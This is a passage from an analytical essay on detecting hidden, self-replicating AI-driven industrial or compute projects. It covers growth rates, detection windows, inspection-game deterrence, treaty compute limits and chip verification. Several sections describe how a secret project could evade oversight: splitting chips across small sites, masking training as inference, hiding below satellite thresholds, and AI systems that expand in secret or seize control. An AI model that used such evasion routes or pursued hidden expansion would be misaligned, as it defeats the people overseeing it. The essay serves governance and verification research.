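in total. With v = 1, a one-tonne store is enough for ten doublings, from one Autofac to about a thousand. A store of about 1,000 tonnes is enough for twenty, to about a million. After that, growth is only as fast as deliveries. If 100 kilograms arrive each week, the project can add 100 Autofacs a week, whether it already has a thousand or a million. Missing vitamins would therefore stop a project eventually, but a store of small, durable parts could postpone that for many doublings.

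Feynman imagined a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. They would have used about a million tonnes of starter packs, so his plan depends on an outside electronics industry that expands as fast as the Autofacs do. It also depends on windmills that he had not yet designed, which would have to supply 3 terawatts (3 kilowatts per Autofac), nearly as much electricity as the world now generates.

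### The dispute over chips

Advanced chips are probably the hardest components for a self-replicating system to make locally. Chipmaking uses more than 50 kinds of specialised equipment and hundreds of different materials, according to Isaacs's Senate testimony (2025). A typical plant has 1,200 machines that cost millions of dollars each, and many of them contain hundreds or thousands of subsystems with their own lasers, optics and control chips. A leading plant cost less than $1 billion before the 2000s and now costs more than $10 billion, according to Zhuo and Tiew's *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing*.

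In the comments on the first part of Binder's series, a reader suggested that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling all equipment every year. Binder replied that chips, even if expensive, are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. He thought such an economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip plants earlier. The reader doubted that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought the shortage might appear only after several doublings, but still expected fast industrial growth overall. Another commenter asked whether only the most advanced chips were a problem, since older kinds might be much easier to produce in bulk.

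Binder admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his data. This is a real weakness, because input-output tables measure purchases in dollars, and the calculation assumes that twice the spending buys twice the output. If only one firm in the world can make a certain machine, a tenfold increase in orders may only lengthen the wait. The tables also cover the American economy, while most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Binder's argument is stronger for the long run, in which an automated economy has years to build more chip plants and the machines that equip them. The worry about a chip bottleneck applies best to the first few doublings, when those machines are still scarce.

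An economy might also manage with fewer or simpler chips. Feynman's design keeps the AI in a distant data centre, so each machine needs only basic electronics, and one server can direct many robots. But the servers use advanced chips, and a project that made its own would have to reproduce the world's most complicated supply chain.

### Robots that build robots

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a $38 million plant, opened by the Japanese firm Fanuc in January 1981, in which industrial robots made other industrial robots. The plant ran with nobody inside for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc expected to need about 100 supervisors and to make robots and other electronic equipment worth $70 million in the first year. By the formula T ≈ 0.69 / g, that output would imply a doubling time of about four and a half months, but the $70 million includes the value of everything Fanuc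 bought from suppliers. The plant's overall closure was low because it automated only one stage of production and did not build its own buildings, mines or chip plants.

Binder wrote in August 2026 that the factories and machines needed to automate production still did not exist. He thinks robot arms are good enough, since industrial robots have been stronger and more precise than people for decades. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. But he thinks robots lack intelligent control. Systems trained on recordings of people operating machines can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but maintaining a chip plant or repairing a broken excavator takes years of practical experience.

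There are also few robots so far. By Forethought's count in 2025, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and the world's total stock of robots had taken six years to double. Demand and human labour set that pace, so it doesn't show how fast robots could multiply if they built one another. The figures do show how far an automated economy would have to develop before any of the faster rates applied. Herd's guess that robots might restart industry without people within about ten years is about this earlier stage, and Binder's growth rates can't tell us whether it is right. Binder leaves open whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

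### A whole economy and a hidden seed

Nearly all these estimates describe a whole economy that grows in the open. Binder's fast-growing economy contains hundreds of specialised industries, each large enough to use efficient equipment, while a hidden seed would have to do the same jobs with a few general-purpose machines. Ordering even a replacement bearing from a supplier would make it less independent. Some equipment also has a minimum size. Feynman guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time, because smaller batches lose heat too quickly, and that one such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. A smaller group would have to leave the mill mostly idle or bring in steel.

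Of these figures, only Feynman's five weeks refers to a small system, and even the Autofac is not a complete seed, because it relies on a data centre, an electricity supply, deliveries of steel and a continuing supply of starter packs.

Small systems may have one advantage in speed. In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Feynman argued that a project should multiply small machines first and build full-sized ones only at the end, because miniature tools finish their work sooner. He conceded that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not shrink well. If he is right about the rest, a seed might grow faster than Binder's economy until its stores ran out.

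A 100-tonne seed would have to double about twenty times to reach 100 million tonnes of equipment. That would take about two years at Feynman's five weeks per doubling, and more than twenty years at the 1.2 years per doubling that Binder calculates for an entire economy after accounting for depletion and delays. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to a real seed's, and without suppliers a seed might grow more slowly than either.

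## The arithmetic of finding a growing project in time

If a hidden seed takes two years, or twenty, to grow to 100 million tonnes, enforcers may have many chances to find it. Whether somebody has to notice *every* attempt, as Herd wrote, depends on how long the search can go on, how many attempts there are, and how fast everyone else is growing. Simple algebra shows how these quantities combine. Nobody has measured them for a real project, so the worked examples use round, invented numbers.

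### How long enforcers have

Let D be the size at which somebody could first notice a project, and U the size at which nobody can stop it any more. If the project doubles in every period T, the detection window is

W = T × log₂(U/D).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between D and U. If U is 1,000 times D, there are about ten, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose inspectors check once a month, and each check has a 10 percent chance of finding the project, regardless of earlier results. The chance that they miss it in all n checks during the window is 0.9ⁿ.

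| Doubling time | Detection window | Monthly checks in the window | Chance of missing the project throughout | Success rate per check that would cut this chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 years | 120 | 0.0003% | 4% |
| One month | 10 months | 10 | 35% | 37% |
| One week | 10 weeks | 2.3 | 78% | 87% |

The same inspectors with the same equipment would almost certainly catch the slow project and usually miss the fastest one. They could partly make up for this by checking more often. Weekly checks on a project that doubles weekly would give them ten chances again and bring the miss rate back to 35 percent, if a hurried weekly check is as good as a monthly one.

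Better sensors help less than one might expect, because D is inside the logarithm. Inspectors who can detect projects half as large gain one doubling time, which is a year for the slow project but only a week for the fast one. Halving a project's growth rate, for example through a shortage of imported parts, doubles the whole window.

U can also fall. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where agreements to control AI hardware would stop working. One concern it raises is that better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous project needs. If U halves every year while the project doubles every year, the gap between them closes twice as fast, and a ten-year window shrinks to five. If U falls below D, there is no window, because the project becomes unstoppable before anyone could notice it.

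Assuming a constant 10 percent chance per check is too simple, since large projects are easier to see. Suppose inspectors check once per doubling, and their chance of finding the project starts at 0.1 percent and doubles each time, reaching 51 percent at the tenth check. They would miss the project 28 percent of the time. About two-thirds of their discoveries would come at the last two checks, when the project was already a quarter or half of the way to U.

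Late discoveries are a problem because enforcers also need time to act. Suppose they need three months to halt a project. They would have to find a project that doubles yearly before it reached 84 percent of U, and one that doubles monthly before it reached an eighth of U. A project that doubles weekly grows about 8,000-fold in three months, so if U is 1,000 times D, enforcers would have to find it before it was large enough to detect.

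Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it bases its detection targets on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. It cautiously assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else in secret. Cochran points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that the agency estimates this step takes 7 to 10 days if the state starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, yet aims to detect the diversion within a month. The goal is three months for material in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

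Cochran's main complaint is that even a month is too little time to respond. The agency's staff have to write a report, its board has to take the matter to the UN Security Council, and diplomats then have to persuade the state to stop. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because resources were tight and member states were reluctant. An inspection system could therefore detect every violation on schedule and still be too late to prevent a weapon.

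### Many attempts

If there are N attempts, and enforcers miss each one with probability m independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ,

which is close to N × m when that product is small. To keep the total risk below some tolerated level e, the miss rate per attempt must therefore stay near e/N. With 1,000 attempts and a tolerated risk of 1 percent, enforcers can miss only one attempt in 100,000.

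Monthly checks would meet this standard if each had a 10 percent chance of finding a project that doubles yearly. Each check would need a 68 percent chance if the project doubled monthly, and more than 99 percent if it doubled weekly. The standard is somewhat looser if many attempts would stall anyway. If only one undetected attempt in ten would ever reach U, enforcers could miss one attempt in 10,000.

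These calculations assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI systems. Copies of one model are likely to choose the same hiding place, and if all 1,000 attempts use one method, they tend to succeed or fail together. For a given miss rate per attempt, this makes it less likely that at least one gets through. In the extreme case, where either all succeed or all fail, the total risk is m rather than 1,000 × m. Finding one project would also show inspectors how to find the others.

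But a shared method of hiding makes a very low miss rate much harder to achieve. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that some method defeats every sensor the inspectors have. If it does, all 120 monthly checks fail for the same reason, and many projects may escape at once. The miss rate therefore stays at about 5 percent instead of falling to 0.0003 percent, and more checks of the same kind would not lower it. Inspectors would need checks that fail for different reasons, such as detecting waste heat, tracking purchases and using informers.

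### When a hidden project would overtake everyone else

Both calculations leave open how large U is. One possible standard is the point at which the hidden project equals everything its opponents have. Let the hidden stock start at A and grow at a continuous rate a, while the others' stock starts at B and grows at rate b. They are equal when A × e^(at) = B × e^(bt), which happens after

t = ln(B/A) / (a − b).

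If b is at least as large as a, a smaller hidden stock never catches up.

A seed that starts at one-millionth of the rest of the world's stock and doubles every year overtakes the others after about 21 years if they grow by 3 percent a year. If it doubles every month, it needs about 20 months. In either case, it spends roughly the first half of that time below a thousandth of the others' stock. If inspectors can first notice it at a thousandth, they still have about ten years in the first case, or ten months in the second, before it overtakes the others.

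When a seed grows only slightly faster than its opponents, their growth greatly lengthens the time it needs to catch up. Binder estimated that a fully automated economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 a year, allowing for construction delays but not consumption. Against opponents growing that fast, a seed that doubled every year would need more than 130 years to catch up, and a seed that grew more slowly than they did would never catch up. Writers disagree about whether the opponents would grow that quickly.

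A hidden project might also start much larger. *Introducing Plan A* discusses a proposed deal between the United States and China to control AI chips. It reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the proposal, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If one owner secretly held the other 1.5 percent and could double that stock every year, it would overtake opponents growing at 3 percent a year in about six years. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of compute). An owner who could neither buy nor make more chips would have to rely on better software to grow.

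U could also be lower or higher than equality. A project that specialised in weapons might become unstoppable at a tenth of its opponents' size, which would bring the date forward by about three and a half years in the example of yearly doubling. If its opponents were quick to unite and attack, the project might have to grow larger than them.

On these calculations, a governance order has to catch attempts before U, with enough time left to act, but it doesn't have to catch them as soon as they begin. If projects double yearly, requiring enforcers to catch "every instance" is too strict, because they can overlook a project dozens of times and still stop it. If projects double weekly, the requirement is close to right, since a single missed check may use up nearly half of the time available.

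### Deterrence

Enforcers also benefit from anything that lowers N, because they don't have to find attempts that nobody makes. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an "inspectee" who might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the field began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance.

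Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, takes the simple case of fare dodging and calculates how often Munich's transport operator should check tickets if passengers care only about money. A passenger will buy a ticket once the average fine per trip without one exceeds the fare. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check slightly more than one passenger in twenty.

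Avenhaus's model of arms control works in much the same way. Let obeying the treaty be worth zero to a state, an undetected violation be worth a gain G, and a detected one cost it a penalty S. If inspectors miss a violation with probability m, breaking the treaty is worth mG − (1 − m)S on average. The state obeys if this is negative, which means that

m < 1 / (1 + G/S).

If the gain equals the penalty, inspectors deter the state by catching more than half of violations. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they must catch more than 90 percent. Both standards are far easier to meet than a limit of one miss in 100,000. Even the inspectors in the table who miss 35 percent of projects that double monthly would deter any actor whose gain was less than about 1.9 times the penalty. And if deterrence cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to ten, enforcers could miss one attempt in 1,000 and still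 keep the total risk near 1 percent. The IAEA's safeguards officially aim to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection" (quoted in Cochran).

The detection rate in this formula combines the chance that inspectors visit a site with the chance that they notice a violation there. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the two, using λ for the probability that an inspection catches a violator. If inspectors visit half of all sites and λ is 60 percent, they would catch 30 percent of violators.

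Timing affects deterrence too. Another of Avenhaus's models has a single interim inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end, and the violator's gain grows steadily until discovery. If inspections never err and the inspectee can see when the interim one happens, the penalty needed to deter a violation must exceed half the gain from a full year of undetected violation. If the inspectee cannot see it, about 37 percent of that gain is enough. A project that keeps doubling makes most of its gain near the end, so these figures would not carry over exactly.

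### Why inspectors have to commit themselves

Harsh penalties do not always reduce violations. If everyone obeys, inspections are a waste of money and the inspector would rather stop. If the inspector stops, people start to cheat. The simplest inspection game settles into an equilibrium in which both sides act at random, and *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the probability of a violation as

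x* = k/r,

where k is the cost of an inspection and r the inspector's reward for catching somebody. The penalty does not appear in the formula. A harsher penalty leads the inspector to check less often, until cheating is as attractive as before. If an inspection costs a fifth of the reward, 20 percent of inspectees cheat, however severe the punishment. A fare system can live with that, but a governance order that could not survive one successful attempt would need something better.

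The inspector can avoid this result by committing in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has only a few inspections to spread over many periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule and keeps to it even when nobody seems to be cheating, the inspectee obeys as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, the inspectee is no longer deterred, so an inspector should not reveal that none are left.

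In von Stengel's model, the violator's reward can rise with each violation, as it would in a growing project. His example is a thief who steals nuclear material repeatedly and gains most on finally having enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have succeeded or what they were worth, so inspectors could follow it without knowing how far a hidden project had got. An inspection in the model can reveal only what happens in the same period, which is pessimistic because a hidden factory would still be there a month later. The model is also optimistic in one way, since its inspectors never overlook a violation during a visit.

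False alarms make it more important for the inspector to commit to a policy. Avenhaus shows that if inspections sometimes accuse the innocent, universal obedience is not stable in the ordinary game, because inspecting would then bring the inspector nothing but false alarms. It becomes stable if the inspector credibly announces a policy and sticks to it. False alarms could still create considerable work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough to run 100 H100 chips. If monthly checks wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 100 to 300 innocent sites to investigate every month.

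### When deterrence fails

An actor who expects to win outright is hard to deter. The gain G could be control of everything, and the penalty deters much less if nobody will be left to impose it. If G is a million times S, inspectors can deter the actor only if they miss fewer than one violation in a million. This requires better detection than the budget for 1,000 attempts did.

Deterrence also fails if the penalty is close to zero. An AI system that expects its developers to delete it anyway loses little by getting caught. To include such cases, let P be the value to the actor of obeying the rules, which Avenhaus sets at zero. The same algebra then gives

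m < (S + P) / (S + G).

If obeying is worth −S or less, no inspection can deter the actor, who would rather be caught for certain than obey. An owner who believes a rival is about to build up in secret, as in Herd's 2024 scenario, may be in this position.

A positive P has the opposite effect. If G is nine times S, inspectors must catch more than 90 percent of violations when obeying is worth nothing, but only half when it is worth four times S. Once obeying is worth more than G, the actor has no reason to cheat even without inspections. *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on this effect when it claims that the gains from trade between humans and AI systems would far exceed those from war. That claim is least certain for an AI system that could seize everything by force.

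Deterrence depends on an actor's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. An overconfident AI system might attempt an expansion that inspectors were almost sure to discover. If inspectors reveal what they can detect, they may discourage some projects but teach others what to avoid.

### The unknown inputs

The doubling time is the most important unknown for a real seed. If U is 1,000 times D, Feynman's estimate of five weeks per doubling would give a window of about 50 weeks, while Binder's estimate of 1.2 years for a whole economy would give about 12 years.

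There is some evidence about D for computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner does not try to hide them. This threshold comes from one analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who tries to hide a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A tenfold error in D changes the window by 3.3 doublings, which is more than three years for a project that doubles yearly. For a hidden factory, D would depend on its design.

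U is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the weapons, growth and unity of everyone else at the time. The number of attempts depends on the motives of AI systems and their owners. Deterrence adds another unknown, because a penalty only deters an actor that wants to avoid it, as states usually want to avoid sanctions and fare dodgers want to avoid fines. Nobody yet knows what an AI system with its own goals would regard as a loss, or whether a threat to shut down one copy would matter to it if others kept running.

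## Detecting self-improvement on computers

A satellite or a customs officer couldn't see an AI system find a better training algorithm or copy a model, because an algorithm is an idea and a model is a file. But both need chips to run, and chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell, install and power. Most proposals for checking whether a country or company is limiting its AI development therefore start with compute.

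Few firms can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Scher (2025) estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the processors, though he called this speculative. He compared one H100 chip's power use to an average home's, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s needs as much electricity as a town.

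### MIRI's proposed limits

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, for such a halt. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

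| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model on a medium scale | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips together or linking them | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses. The ban on new models starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything.

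The limit on chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They would reach 10²³, the limit for further training of an existing model, in 73 days, or in about five months at half speed. Developers have released the weights of many capable models, so a small secret project could start from one. The limit on chips is therefore a much weaker barrier to improving an existing model than to training a large new one.

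### From declaration to inspection

Under the draft, states would have 120 days to list every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors would then check the list against manufacturers' sales records and count the chips on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Cameras could confirm that counted chips stay where they are. Future chips might also prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since a long delay would show that a chip was far away. But each chip would have to sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

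Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to have the owner declare every job and save enough data for inspectors to repeat parts of it. If they repeat n randomly chosen pieces and all the results match, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3/n of the pieces were false. For example, 300 successful checks would suggest that less than 1 percent of the declared work was false.

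Even 1 percent of a large data centre's work is too much to leave unverified. If 100,000 H100s run at half speed for a year, 1 percent of their work is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 15 times MIRI's limit for a new model. To rule out a single hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need about 4,700 checks in the year, or 13 a day, all of them passed. That seems manageable, but it assumes that every check of falsely declared work would expose it and that the owner declared everything the chips did.

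Power meters could test the second assumption by measuring how much work the chips did in total. The owner would then have to show that the declared jobs account for nearly all of that work. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only slow links to other groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run.

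### Searching for undeclared sites

None of this helps with undeclared chips. A 10-megawatt data centre is usually recognisable from above because it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one automated system for reading satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

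The table shows what an outsider could see of each site and how quickly the site could reach MIRI's limit for a new model. The times assume that the computers run at full speed, so real training would probably take at least twice as long.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
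| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site that satellites would probably overlook could therefore break the limit within a month. Enforcers would need purchase records, electricity data or informants to find it.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose constantly monitoring power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits to investigate anything unusual. They want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

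Employees may know about self-improvement work that no sensor can detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards should work best against a company or government project with many staff. They would be much less useful against an AI system that ran its own copies on stolen or rented chips and had no human insiders.

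### How ready the methods are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They believe that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
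| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Serious technical and security problems; some chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked copy the data passing between chips | Might fit existing chips, but need development |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use test whether declared jobs add up | Might fit existing chips, but also need trusted computers for rechecking |
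| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start now; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Need little preparation; people may lie |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already available; hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until researchers do substantial further work. Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that most of the methods they studied need years of work, but they think engineers could design and test one secure device for monitoring existing chips in less than two years.

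Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they introduced them today. They think states could do so after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires monitoring devices inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests. Their estimate is fairly cautious because they assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that training across many sites works almost as well as training at one.

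The three reports broadly agree, but they are not independent. Scher contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

In 2026, researchers were still developing individual parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare it with the owner's declarations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concerns getting exactly the same output when a job is rerun. If the outputs differ slightly, inspectors have to decide whether the difference is a harmless rounding error or evidence of cheating.

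### Limits on automated research

An existing AI system can do AI research without a large new training run. It can read papers, write code and run small experiments, and this work may be hard to distinguish from ordinary use of the model by measuring power. Slow links between groups of chips would not prevent it, because models can still answer questions when the links are slow.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can automate much of AI development, a treaty must control how people use models as well as how they train them. Their draft treaty focuses on training. In August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, so the draft may already need controls on use.

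Scher lists 28 mechanisms for research limits. Inspectors could monitor whether models are doing forbidden research, or allow chips to run only approved models. States could also try to stop models that are good at AI research from spreading. He thinks automation would make enforcement harder in one way, because AI researchers are easier to copy and hide than human ones. But intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people.

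*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends more oversight of data centres that run automated research, and plans for pausing particular jobs. Pausing a job requires somebody to recognise it in time, which would be easiest inside the companies running the jobs.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could detect self-improvement now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of chip use. They would examine the largest computing jobs first. They could also check how long AI agents work unsupervised and whether any have started a training run by themselves. Most AI companies already keep the necessary records for their own purposes.

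This differs from the estimates of several years mainly because the two sides expect to keep different amounts of secrecy. Baker and colleagues want verification that protects models, data and code. AI Frontiers accepts that rivals would see a great deal, arguing that determined states can steal most company secrets anyway. Scher and Thiergart had also argued that physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments worried enough to open their laboratories could therefore start much sooner than those that insisted on confidentiality.

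Hiring inspectors could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors inside known companies would also not see projects elsewhere. To detect those, AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data, which have the weaknesses already described.

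### Warning without limits

Rival states might agree to warn each other about their AI development before they would agree to stop it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an arrangement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and allow it to be monitored. Both could keep developing AI without fearing a complete surprise.

This appeals only to states that do not expect a small lead to become permanent, since a country that hopes to win outright has little reason to announce its progress. The warning also has to arrive before training ends, because the owner can then copy the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

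Daley also describes how better monitoring could make agreement harder. Records that show whether a training run is legal may also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. The country then restricts access, and its rival becomes less certain and more likely to demand intrusive checks. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond compliance, but he admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

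A pause also gets harder to maintain with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop while the world's compute continues to grow. With more compute, a secret project would need less time to reach the frontier where the others stopped, leaving them less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries extends it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but cheaper monitoring would help any agreement in which monitoring has to cost less than the countries gain from cooperating.

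### How fast the limits would become outdated

A limit on training compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,000 after about two years and 100 after about four, few enough to hide in a shipping container.

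Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself.

A ban on research might slow this down. Scher informally guesses that it would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the necessary compute would fall by only about 1 to 10 percent a year, and the shift from 10,000 chips to 100 would take at least 40 years. A treaty could adjust to that rate fairly easily. But in the fastest scenario of Davidson and colleagues, AI systems make software a million times more efficient within months, which would leave a treaty no time to adjust.

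The slow rate depends on enforcing the research ban, which would be difficult. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. His evidence also suggests that such clusters have limits, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project could explore ideas with few chips but would eventually need more to find out which of its discoveries were useful.

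### Scattered chips, lost chips and permitted work

A project could spread its chips over many places. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would have just over 1,000 in total, though no single site would be large enough to require declaration. MIRI's draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together. Companies have little reason to train this way while large data centres are legal, but Scher and Thiergart expect violators to try it once such centres are illegal.

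Chips that have already been sold leave another gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, assembled in one place and running at full speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Perfect tracking of new chips would not locate the missing ones, although it would stop their owners from adding to them.

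An owner could also improve an AI system inside a declared data centre, by training a model for short periods between customers' requests and reporting the whole day as customer service. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this by comparing declared work with the electric current that chips draw. Researchers have published recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips that include training hidden in this way, so others can now test detectors on known examples. Someone who knew how a detector worked might still be able to disguise the training.

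Some improvement needs no additional training. A reasoning model can solve harder problems by computing for longer before it answers, and a limit on training runs would not cover this extra computation.

### A hidden industry that makes its own chips

Every method for tracking new chips relies on few places being able to make them. A hidden industry that made its own chips would not appear in any sales record. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for leading AI chips are infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

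How much closure a project would need depends on its goal. To run a single hidden chip plant, it would have to obtain the machines once and keep getting materials and spare parts. It could then stop buying chips, but it would still depend on the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Its stock of chips would grow by a roughly fixed number each month instead of doubling, because it could not build a second plant.

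To double its chip production without outside help, the project would have to make every kind of chipmaking equipment, the parts for that equipment, and the memory and packaging for the finished chips. If it lacked only the lithography machine, its second plant would still produce no advanced chips. The project could leave gaps in this supply chain only if they were small enough to fill from a hidden stockpile.

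Feynman's Autofac needed about one kilogram of imported parts for each copy, which would be easy to store. Lithography machines would be much harder to hide. If each new plant needed one, a store of seven would allow three doublings, from one plant to eight. Ten doublings would take 1,023 machines, all from one manufacturer, and inspectors could monitor its sales.

The project could use simpler chips. If they were a tenth as powerful, about two years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would make up the difference. Simpler chips need less advanced machinery, so better algorithms would reduce both the compute and the closure the project needs. MIRI's draft defines advanced chips as those of the 28-nanometre generation or later. That generation entered production around 2011, so a plant using older methods could fall outside the draft's rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that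 even a plant for simpler chips would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Enforcers would then have to look for the plant and for the materials and electricity it used.

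## Detecting hidden factories, mines and power plants

Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat, so we can use heat to estimate roughly how large a hidden project could be when somebody noticed it. If making a kilogram of machinery from raw materials takes 50 megajoules, a plausible figure for machines that are mostly steel, a project running on a steady 100 megawatts (MW) could make about 63,000 tonnes of machinery a year. If its stock of machinery doubles every year, it must already have about that much, and it needs ten or eleven more doublings to reach 100 million tonnes. By then it would give off about 160,000 MW of heat.

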